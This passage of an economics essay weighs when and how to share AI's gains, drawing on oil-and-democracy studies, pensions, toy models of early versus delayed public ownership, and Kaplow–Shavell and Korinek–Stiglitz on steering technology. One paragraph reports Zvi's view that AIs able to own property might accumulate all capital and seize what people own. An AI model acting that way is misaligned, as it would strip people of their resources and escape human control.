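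Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, dealt with this by using the timing and size of discoveries, which depend heavily on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, pushes a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. In his summary for Naked Capitalism, *More oil, less democracy* (2011), he put the effect at about 15 points for countries that were not democracies at the time, roughly the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. He found essentially no effect in existing democracies. His estimates were less precise when he measured oil per person, which is slightly awkward for the theory, since a ruler who wants to manage without taxes presumably needs a lot of oil money for each citizen.

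Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied twelve countries individually. For each, they combined countries without a similar oil shock into a weighted mix, called a synthetic control, that matched the country's democracy level and other characteristics beforehand. They then compared each country with its synthetic control after its oil discoveries had peaked. On average, democracy ended up 8% lower in the actual countries than in the synthetic controls. But India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Twelve countries is a small sample, and only a few of them were established democracies.

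If oil money lets rulers ignore their citizens, losing it should force them to start listening again. The most informative study is *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), which followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the group average. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 percentage points above trend. The gain was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980, by which time most oil exporters had taken over revenue that used to go to foreign companies. It was about 20 points for the larger producers among them, though there were only six.

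The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and had fallen by about 10 percentage points of national income after ten years. Pro-democracy protests grew and elections became more competitive. Andersen and colleagues can't rule out that something else happened at the same time, but they consider it unlikely. Even after these gains, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

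Other studies have found a weaker or less consistent link between oil and democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and political freedom. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the resource curse predicts, although this is an early verdict. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though the link varied a good deal by region and institutions.

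These results suggest that oil money helps autocrats stay in power but rarely turns an established democracy into an autocracy. This counts against the strong version of the argument, in which people keep their rights only as long as someone needs them. But people can keep their votes and still lose much of a windfall to theft. Masi and Ricciuti describe a study of Brazilian towns in which extra revenue from outside increased corruption, strengthened incumbents and lowered the quality of politicians.

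Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It saves its oil money in a public fund worth over $300,000 per person, and its citizens are among the richest and freest in the world. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press well before anyone found oil. Its example supports building good institutions before the wealth arrives much more strongly than it supports making payments before then.

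Norway's government also still needs its citizens. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, most of the rest comes from people and businesses that do other things, and people still teach in schools and staff the army. The same is true to some extent even in Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75% of revenue. These studies show what happens when governments need less of their citizens' money. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work would go well beyond the cases they cover, because governments would also need less of their citizens' labour and obedience.

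### Votes, pensions and armies

People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and pensioners are the clearest example of how much that can matter. Most of them do no paid work, yet in rich democracies they receive a large share of public spending, which politicians are afraid to cut. If most adults stopped working, people living on public payments would become a majority, which should make them harder to ignore at elections.

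Pensioners have some advantages that displaced workers might lack. Many paid into the system for decades, and most workers have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners can also rely on institutions that still need people. If a government cancelled an election, civil servants could stop working and soldiers could refuse to clear the streets. This protects a retired teacher even though she has no work to withhold. Pensioners show that people can keep a share without working as long as democracy functions, but not that democracy would keep functioning if nobody's cooperation mattered.

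Who staffs the army may matter more than who earns wages. Citizens are probably in a better position to demand a share in a country where workers receive 10% of national income but people still serve as soldiers, judges and tax officials than in one where workers receive 60% but the president commands an automated army. Automating the army is a political choice and need not follow from automation elsewhere, but governments might find it hard to resist if rival countries automate first.

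Trammell and Patel suggest that a group can have power because it can destroy things, as well as because others need it to produce things. AI might give many more people the ability to destroy, for example with engineered viruses. They hope for a system in which people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. Eibl and Hertog's explanation of Oman fits this, since Oman's rulers had more to fear from a revolt than from a strike. But the threat of destruction would be an alarming basis for a welfare state, and better defences against engineered viruses, which nearly everyone wants, would remove this kind of leverage.

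History is also evidence against the claim that wealthy owners will block redistribution. Huang and Manning, in their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, point out that governments have broken up or taken over very powerful companies before. In the 1970s the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to almost 2% of the country's economic output, and the government still broke it up. The British East India Company ruled much of India and had private armies, but the British Crown eventually took it over. Huang and Manning think governments would probably split up, regulate or nationalise an AI company before it reached 1% of world output.

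These examples show that governments can overpower companies, but not that the public will get the money. When the Crown took over from the East India Company, the people of India did not get a vote or a share of the profits. A nationalised AI company might likewise enrich whoever controls the state. By contrast, the American government that broke up Bell answered to voters, so the public had some say in what happened next.

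Drago and Laine rely on a broader historical claim from *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, that every large reduction in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. If so, waiting for voters to level extreme fortunes after AGI looks unwise. But sharing the benefits doesn't require leveling fortunes. A government could pay every household a comfortable income from a much larger economy and still leave the richest people thousands of times richer than everyone else. Taxing the richest enough to fund that income is a much smaller political task than making everyone equal.

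### Would an early promise hold any better?

If the owners of AI become powerful enough to stop a new tax in 2045, they may also be powerful enough to cancel a law from 2027. Huang and Manning raise this objection to the Windfall Clause, but it applies to many other measures too. A constitutional right to a basic income depends on the government obeying the courts, and a public fund depends on the government not raiding it. The case for acting early assumes that people may lose power later, but that loss could also make the early measures useless.

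Suppose an AI company promises a tenth of its profits to the public. It makes 100 this year and owes 10. Breaking the promise would cost it 30 in strikes, lost customers and legal trouble, so it pays. Years later it makes 10,000 and owes 1,000, but it has few workers left to strike and its customers have nowhere else to go. If breaking the promise still costs only 30, it won't pay. The company will keep its promise only if the cost of breaking it grows with the amount it owes. A court that can seize the full amount would ensure this, but only as long as companies have to obey courts.

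Early action is still useful if people lose only part of their power. Cancelling an existing benefit is usually harder than refusing a new one, because recipients notice the loss and organise against it. People might therefore become too weak to win a new payment but remain strong enough to defend an old one. If they keep all their power, they can wait, and if they lose all of it, nothing they won earlier is safe. The case for settling terms early therefore depends on the range between these extremes, which could be wide and last for decades, although nobody has measured it.

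Among early measures, the most secure is money that people have already received and used. If a household pays off its mortgage with a dividend in 2028, no company can cancel that dividend in 2045. Health care and education that people have already had are just as secure. But early payments don't guarantee later ones, so they protect people only to the extent that they provide something lasting.

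Widespread ownership should also last longer than a promise. A government would have to confiscate property openly to take shares from 200 million people, and rich shareholders rely on the same laws that protect those people's property. But owners can still lose out by selling. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply. Drago and Laine describe how a few oligarchs quickly gained control of the country's resources. Even people who keep their assets can lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages.

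Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful for longer. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and AI that individuals and small firms can own and run themselves. They think laws and institutions won't be stable on their own, because the incentive to neglect people would weaken them. They admit their own approach isn't permanent either, but a few extra years would let more people acquire assets and give legislatures time to act. It is hard to say how far this would work, because an employer who could replace an accountant altogether won't pay for a tool that helps her unless keeping her with the tool works better or costs less.

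The remaining measures preserve people's power without distributing money. Governments could keep human soldiers, judges and senior officials, who can refuse orders. They could also make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures, as Amodei proposes, and stop any one company from becoming too large to control, as they did with Bell. These measures protect every other arrangement, including any that voters choose later, and require comparatively little sacrifice now. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that rules limiting AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of AI's advantages may fall behind one that doesn't. A government that keeps human soldiers would have to accept a weaker army unless its rivals did the same.

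## The case that distribution can wait

Few of the people who would leave distribution until later want the gains to stay with a handful of owners. Some think that sharing will be cheap once AI has made the world richer, or that markets already spread much of the gain. Others think that early levies would delay AI's benefits for everybody, or that nobody knows enough yet to design a good scheme. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the others.

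### A small slice of a much larger economy

Suppose a country wants to pay every resident $40,000 a year. If average income is $80,000, the payments equal half of the country's income. If AI raises average income to $800,000, they equal 5%. The people who fund the payments would also be far richer. Someone who gives up a tenth of her income after it has risen tenfold still has nine times what she started with, and she will probably resist less than someone who gives up a tenth of an income that never grew.

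In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but the world to get richer so quickly that people could seriously consider policies that had never been possible before. He suggested first solving alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Marginal Revolution's *A final remark on AGI and taxation* (2026) goes further and concludes that people who expect AGI should be asking for tax cuts. It argues that the American government will have to raise taxes to deal with its debts unless AGI arrives, in which case the economy will produce so much more that higher taxes won't be needed.

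Governments can also support people who don't work, as they do with pensions. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe how such transfers could continue even if nobody needed the recipients' labour. A rich person who cheats on their taxes faces a legal system funded by other rich people's taxes, and those people keep paying because they would face it too if they stopped.

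How long people would have to wait depends heavily on the growth rate. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, 5% of world output pays everyone $40,000 a year. For 8 billion people, that takes a world economy nearly eighty times its 2017 size. Growing that much from 2017 would take about 24 years at 20% a year, but about 90 years at 5%. Someone who expects AI to add only a percentage point or two to growth can't use this argument to ask people alive today to wait.

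Even if growth is very fast, the argument still assumes that cost is what stops people from sharing. Yet a small share of world output would already help a great deal. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to Dennis and colleagues, and on current trends 590 million still will in 2030. Giving each of the 700 million an extra dollar a day would cost about $256 billion a year, or 0.3% of 2017 world output. If rich countries have not given 0.3%, it is hard to be confident that they will give the same sum once growth has reduced it to 0.03% of output. They treat their own voters much better, so the argument is more convincing for low-paid workers in rich countries than for those in poor ones.

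Growth also leaves some things as scarce as before. Even if everyone were a millionaire, beach houses would still go to the highest bidders, and political influence might too. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings", but still finds something wrong with a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the universe's resources forever. That concentration of control matters to people who care about domination, even if it doesn't matter to those who care only about absolute living standards.

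Altman also wrote in *Three Observations*, a few months before *The Gentle Singularity*, that technological progress usually improves health and prosperity on average, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and may require new ideas. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that by April 2026 Altman was calling for a "New Deal". Critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

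### What innovators keep

If competition passes most of the value of AI on to its users, there may be much less left to redistribute than AI's total value suggests. The best-known evidence is the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which examines how much of the value of new technology innovators keep as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. If they kept most of it, profits would have risen sharply as productivity rose. Nordhaus compared the two for American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and found that very little of the gain had gone into extra profits.

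He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of what an innovation saves, and that competitors then erode this extra profit by about 20% a year. If an invention saves $100 a year, the inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while the saving continues. Over the life of the invention, the innovator's share is about 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite the study, put it at around 3%. Both figures are averages for a whole economy, and a firm with a strong patent or a monopoly can keep far more.

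Consumer AI seems to fit the pattern so far. Americans' estimated surplus from chatbots is $172 billion a year, while consumers worldwide paid $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of that, sellers would have received only about 8% of the combined value, before costs.

The benefits don't go mainly to the rich, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users with higher incomes valued chatbots only slightly more, and that a college degree or living in a city made no clear difference. How often people used the tools mattered most, with the typical regular user valuing them at about $37 a month more than an infrequent user. Paying for a subscription added only $2.90, which suggests people on free versions get most of the value. If a user on $30,000 a year and one on $150,000 both value their chatbots at the average of $124.50 a month, the benefit equals 5%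 of the first user's income and 1% of the second's.

These figures cover only people who already use AI. That group grew from 45% of American adults in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, but the survey can't show whether poorer people are less likely to become users. In their July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average user's valuation had slipped slightly since March, so the total rose only because more people were using AI.

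Markets can also take a long time to spread a technology. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s and did not finish until the 1940s. Software spreads faster, but only to people with devices and a decent internet connection.

A more serious problem is that Nordhaus's estimate may not carry over to people who lose income to AI. Suppose a translator earns $50,000 and AI halves the price of everything she buys. If she keeps her income, she can buy twice as much. If her income falls to $20,000, she can buy only what $40,000 used to buy, a fifth less than before. That can happen even if the AI company keeps almost none of the value, because the gains go to customers who still have their jobs.

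In the period Nordhaus studied, wages generally rose with productivity because new machines still required workers. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this pattern, but they cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. If some important tasks still require people, workers' share of income could even rise.

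Nordhaus's definition of profit leaves out the normal return on investment. If robots did all the work and competition removed all profits above that return, innovators would keep close to 0% on his measure, but the robots' owners would still receive nearly all the income.

The market argument is therefore strongest if AI changes work slowly. Korinek and Suh, quoted in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, found that wages may rise for ever if automation is slow enough, but can collapse early if it outpaces investment in new machines and buildings. This makes the two arguments for waiting hard to combine. Sharing can become cheap within a generation only if growth is explosive, and explosive growth probably requires the kind of automation that would stop wages from spreading the gains.

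### Lives lost to delay

A levy on AI takes money that companies might have invested and makes investment less attractive. Trammell and Patel expect this to matter more under full automation than today. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so a lower rate of saving doesn't slow it permanently. But if robots can build more robots, less saving means slower growth for as long as the levy lasts. This is a theoretical result, and it leaves open how much a particular levy would slow AI.

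Even a small delay in technological progress could mean a very large loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other star systems. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. If so, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with each second of delay. That seems like a reason to reject anything that slows technology down.

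Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction or a similar permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk by one chance in a billion. Someone who accepts this reasoning should care far more about whether sharing makes catastrophe more or less likely than about the delay a levy causes.

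Speed matters more to someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this view and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below a third.

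Bostrom's fuller models allow AI to become safer over time, and in many of them the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want speed in these models, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, would probably slow AI whatever their purpose. Someone who puts the worst-off first could therefore oppose an early tax.

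Some people reject this kind of gamble altogether. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

But even someone who accepts the gamble has to care about distribution, because the highest risk worth taking depends on who gets the benefits, a question Bostrom leaves outside the scope of his paper. If only one person in ten gets the treatment that reverses ageing, and the rest live the 40 more years they would have had anyway, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. If one person in a hundred gets the treatment, it falls to 25%. For someone who knows she will never get it, no risk is worth taking. A credible promise of access would restore much of the case for speed, and nobody would need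 to pay for it until the treatment existed.

Governments also have some control over how much a levy slows progress. Trammell and Patel note that, in a simple model of a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving if the government returned the revenue equally to everyone. Taxing land would not reduce the amount of land, although land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Governments could also offset some of the delay by speeding up other steps. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. If they could safely cut a year from that, patients would get the drug sooner even if a levy delayed its discovery by a month.

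### Designing for gains nobody has seen

A tax on industrial robots, passed in 2017 to pay for displaced workers, would have raised nothing from the chatbots that arrived five years later. A tax on AI developers could likewise miss most of the money if competition pushed their prices down and the profits went to chipmakers, power companies or businesses that used AI to replace staff.

Even the right kind of tax may change. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) analyse two stages of AI's effect on the economy. In the first, people do less of the work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. A tax on what people buy could raise plenty of money in the first stage but miss much of the economy in the second.

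This problem is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. People can easily change a technology's course early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is hard to change. Amodei describes how the dilemma shaped Anthropic's position on safety rules. In 2023 and 2024 the company worried that detailed laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks, so it supported rules that made developers disclose their safety tests. In June 2026, with clearer evidence of the dangers, he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models. Someone could treat distribution the same way, by measuring job losses and profits now and designing transfers once the pattern is clear.

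The other half of the dilemma counts against waiting. Amodei himself worries that the first steps governments are now taking on AI are at least a year behind the technology. Although a late safety rule can still apply to the next model, a late claim on ownership would mean taking property from existing owners, who may have become very powerful in the meantime.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Parents don't know whether a newborn will want to go to university or start a business, so they save in a form that would pay for either. Similarly, a government could decide that the public should own a tenth of large companies long before it decides whether to spend the returns on cheques, schools or hospitals. If it held a tenth of every industry, it wouldn't need to predict which one would profit most from AI.

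Even broad ownership can miss some of the gains from AI. A fund that bought only publicly traded stock would have no direct stake in the private companies where much of the new AI wealth is appearing. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. The gains might also go to companies in another country, which a domestic scheme could not easily reach. Uncertainty is a strong reason to avoid narrow taxes and detailed spending plans, but a much weaker reason to avoid owning anything.

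### A model of the choice

A simple model, invented here, helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the gains from AI grow at a rate *g* each year, and the public can receive the same percentage of them either later or from the start. If the public waits, there is a yearly risk *h* that it never receives its share, for instance because the owners have become strong enough to block it. If the public owns its share from the start, growth is slower by *d*, and there is a yearly risk *k* that someone undoes the arrangement.

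Say the share is worth 1 today. After *T* years, its expected value is:

- exp((*g* − *h*)*T*) if the public waits
- exp((*g* − *d* − *k*)*T*) if the public owns it from the start

Here exp means continuous compounding. Waiting comes out ahead only when *h* is less than *d* + *k*. With *g* at 20% and *T* at ten years, some possible results are:

| Assumption | *h* | *d* | *k* | Value if postponed | Value if owned from the start |
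|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5% | 2% | 1% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Early sharing slows growth more | 5% | 6% | 1% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Later sharing is very likely to happen | 1% | 2% | 1% | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Early ownership is just as insecure | 5% | 2% | 5% | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Faster growth raises both values equally and doesn't affect which is larger, so the wealth AI creates is not by itself a reason to postpone ownership.

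The last row is a serious challenge to the case for acting early. If the same powerful owners could block a new tax or cancel an old public stake, *k* would be about as high as *h*, and any slowdown would make waiting the better choice. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi doubts that property rights will protect people from AI systems. If AIs can own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital, and at some point they might seize what people own, which would leave little value in either column.

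Fast growth is a good reason to postpone spending, but not to postpone acquiring shares. If a government took shares worth 1 today, sold them and mailed out cheques, people would have the money now but no claim on later growth. If it kept the shares, it would have 5.5 after ten years, on the starting figures. Trammell and Patel similarly advise individuals who want their heirs to have a real share of a fully automated economy to start accumulating capital as early as possible.

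The model leaves out several things that could favour waiting. If early sharing slows growth by 2% a year, the economy will be 18% smaller after ten years than otherwise, and everyone will bear that loss, including people who would have received better wages or new medicines. Later voters might also choose a larger share, and doubling it would offset about seven percentage points of yearly risk over ten years. But the model also compares only averages. On the starting figures, waiting offers a 61% chance of 7.4 and otherwise nothing, while early ownership offers a 90% chance of 6.0. A cautious person would prefer early ownership even if the averages were equal.

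Above all, the model leaves out present need. It gives a dollar the same value no matter who receives it or when, although some people will die before a postponed payment and others need the money for food this week. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, if growth makes a person five times richer over the ten years, 5.5 then is worth about as much to her as 1.1 now, so she gains little by waiting. If her income doesn't grow, 5.5 would be worth far more to her, but she has to get through ten years without it.

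A public fund could partly meet this need by paying out some of its value as it grows. With the starting figures, a fund that paid out 5% a year would pay people about 1.0 over ten years and be worth 3.3 at the end, instead of 5.5. For a family in extreme poverty, that 1.0 could easily be worth more than the 2.2 it cost the fund.

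## The case that distribution is a separate problem from building AI

Someone can want the benefits of AI shared generously and soon, and still think that sharing them is a separate problem from building AI. People who hold this view usually make one of three claims. The priority claim is that safety comes first, because there will be nothing to share if AI escapes human control. The division-of-labour claim is that engineers should build AI and elected governments should decide who gets the money. The policy-design claim is that governments should use taxes and transfers to make incomes fairer, and judge all other rules by efficiency, meaning how much they leave for everyone to divide.

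### Safety first

If there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything, a promised share of its benefits is worth at most 90% of its stated value, however the promise is drafted. Bostrom takes this reasoning to an extreme when he estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years.

But the fact that a catastrophe would leave nothing to share is a weaker reason to put safety first than it seems. The stronger reason is that a catastrophe would kill everyone. For someone promised 1% of the gains, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% makes the promise worth about 1% more, while doubling the promised share makes it worth 100% more. If money were all that mattered, that person would put sharing first.

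Even then, giving safety priority doesn't mean sharing has to wait. A hospital with one doctor on duty treats a heart attack before a broken wrist, but a second doctor can set the wrist in the meantime. The priority claim justifies postponing sharing only if work on sharing takes resources that safety needs. The two mostly don't compete for talent, since few tax lawyers could be testing AI models instead, but they might compete for political attention. If a legislature will pass only one big AI law in the next few years, someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously should want it to be the safety law. The claim also assumes that sharing doesn't affect that risk, and models of AI races suggest that it might.

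### Engineers build, governments distribute

Nobody elected the chief executives of AI companies, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to decide what other people should receive. Governments have tax offices and leaders whom voters can remove. If developers chose who deserved the proceeds of AI, they would gain yet more power over everyone else, which is a good reason for them not to choose.

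The division of labour between companies that build AI and governments that distribute the gains is a weak reason for the companies to ignore distribution. It works only if some government can collect the money and wants to pass it on. The United States can tax a company in California, but Kenya mostly can't, however many Kenyans lose work to that company's products. Companies also lobby over the taxes they will pay, so they take part in distribution even when they describe it as somebody else's job.

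Engineers also affect who earns what before any government acts. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek compares self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that make less-skilled workers more productive by guiding them through complex tasks. He suggests teaching developers how such design choices affect jobs, much as the field already pays attention to algorithmic bias.

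### Taxes for fairness, other rules for efficiency

Economists have a more exact argument for separating distribution from everything else. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, consider a government that taxes high earners' income at 30% and wants to move another 1% of it to the poor. It could use accident law, making rich people pay more than the harm they cause and poor people less, or it could raise the tax rate to 31%. High earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar either way, so they have the same reason to work. But the accident rule also makes rich people spend too much on avoiding accidents and poor people too little. The tax avoids that waste, and the government can divide the savings among everybody.

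In their worked example, accidents cost each person $1,000 under an efficient rule. Under the redistributive rule, they cost someone with no income $500 and someone with $100,000 of income $2,000. If incomes are spread evenly between those two, the average cost is $1,250. Combining the efficient rule with a tax could leave both rich and poor as well off as they are under the redistributive rule, with $250 per person left over.

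The same reasoning applies to a law that protects jobs from AI. Suppose a government requires human translators for all contracts, which gives translators $20,000 more than they would otherwise earn and costs their clients $30,000. If it let the clients use AI, taxed them $25,000 and gave that to the translators, each side would be $5,000 better off than under the law. In Jackson and Kanik's model, only the workers whom AI replaces need such a transfer. Workers who neither build AI nor compete with it gain anyway, because their wages rise in line with total output.

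People who make the policy-design claim often cite a rule from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who argued in the 1950s that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has goals. A government that wants both fast growth and fair incomes therefore can't rely on AI regulation alone. This is a good reason to have a separate policy for distribution, but each policy can still take both goals into account. For example, a government may still need to slow AI development to make distribution manageable.

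Kaplow and Shavell's argument depends on the tax change happening. They compare an inefficient rule with an efficient one plus a matching change to the income tax. If the government lets clients use AI this year and taxes them in fifteen years, or never, the translators have lost $20,000. Kaplow and Shavell discuss the objection that legislatures may redistribute too little, but they leave open what courts should do about it. They doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing.

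Their argument also has limits that matter for AI. It concerns the overall distribution of income, and they expressly leave out claims based on what people deserve, such as a translator's claim that AI companies owe her compensation. It also assumes that the people who gain and the people who lose pay tax to the same government, but no income tax moves money from shareholders in California to translators in Nairobi. Where one income tax covers both groups, the argument strongly supports using it instead of clumsier rules, but gives no reason to delay using it.

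### Choosing what kind of AI to build

Technology affects who gets what, and people choose which technology to develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) imagine a planner who chooses the technology an economy uses. If she can also move money between people freely, she should pick whatever produces the most and then divide the output as she likes, so choosing technology and distributing its benefits are separate problems. If she can't move money at all, technology is her only way to affect incomes, and she should often accept less output to raise the pay of people who need it most. Korinek and Stiglitz place most real governments between these two cases.

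Suppose a country can develop AI that replaces workers, which would give owners 90 and workers 30, or AI that assists workers, which would give each group 55. If transfers lost nothing along the way, the replacing kind could make everyone better off, since owners could give workers 30 and leave both groups with 60. But owners can give up only 35 before they would have done better with the assisting kind, and workers need to receive 25 to do as well as they would have with it. If tax avoidance, administration and lost work use up more than 10 of the 35, no transfer can leave both groups as well off as the assisting AI would. And if the country picks the replacing kind because it expects a transfer that never happens, workers get 30 instead of 55.

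It can be hard to tell which technologies help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when production needs both workers and machines, better machines tend to raise wages more than tools that multiply each worker's output. If every baker needs an oven, a tool that lets one baker do the work of two leaves a bakery with more bakers than it has ovens for, while an oven that does the work of two leaves it short of bakers. The effect on workers also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If they buy hardly any more bread, faster baking means fewer jobs.

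In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people in the field put too much effort into imitating human workers and too little into extending what workers can do. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pottery, but nothing like modern living standards or health, which came mostly from goods nobody had yet thought of. He thinks automation still tempts engineers, who like a target they know is possible, and managers, whose largest cost is usually wages.

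Brynjolfsson also argues that AI can weaken workers' bargaining power. A worker takes her knowledge with her when she leaves, so as long as the company needs it, she can insist on more pay and a say in decisions. Once that knowledge is in software, the company can own and copy it, and she loses that leverage.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, set a stricter test for AI that helps workers. They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The first would show an untrained person which screws to turn, so airlines would no longer need to pay for training and experience. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it would also let junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third would train mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. Acemoglu and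 colleagues count only the third type, technology that creates new tasks, as unambiguously good for workers. Such technology has mattered a great deal, since more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

They think companies invest too little in this kind of AI, partly because firms see more profit in automation and partly because AI researchers treat AGI as the highest goal. Their proposals include changing a tax code that favours machines over workers and giving workers property rights over their expertise. Acemoglu (2025) argues more generally in *Nobel Lecture* that a society's choice of technology helps determine which distributions of resources it can reach.

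In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the argument for such AI. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill tends to make that skill worth less. Schools do this too. People who could read did very well when few others could, but nobody thinks universal education was bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a tool's effects, since software that makes experienced teachers better might also let many more people teach. He thinks economists should first show what the market is getting wrong, as they did with pollution.

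There are at least two real answers to Gans. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have bargaining power, firms choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even if it produces less. This wastes output as well as hurting workers. Brynjolfsson adds that when someone loses her job, her family and neighbours bear costs that her former employer doesn't pay. But an official can't use these arguments to determine whether a particular piece of software deserves a subsidy. Policies that don't require guessing, such as taxing labour less heavily relative to machines, are safer.

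A more serious problem for steering is that AGI could do the new jobs too. A mechanic who retrains to maintain spacecraft has a job only until AI can do that work. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI will usually work better as an assistant than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be almost flawless. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

In a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that steering at first becomes more useful as technology makes labour less valuable, but that past a certain point its benefits decline and governments should rely more on redistribution. Steering would then aim more at people's wellbeing than at their productivity. In the INET article, Korinek presents steering as a way to gain time to build institutions that can support people without wages.

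Steering also helps most where the safety net is weakest, so it is especially valuable to poor countries, few of which have much influence over what AI developers build.

### How the prize affects the race

Sharing could also change how carefully developers build AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before they know that it is safe. The model uses five quantities:

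- *V* is the value of AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the damage to each rival if it isn't.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it, which only the first to deploy pays.
- *S* is the fraction of *V* that goes to the rival who comes second.

The expected payoffs are then:

- Going first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Going second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

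The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe hurts both rivals no matter who causes it, so it cancels when a rival compares going first with going second. The difference is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, and each rival wants to go first whenever this is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses "suicide region" for situations where rivals rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

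Suppose AGI is worth 100, has an 80% chance of being safe, would cost each rival 500 if it went wrong, and costs 10 to deploy. If neither rival deployed it, both would get 0. Tan's equations then give these payoffs:

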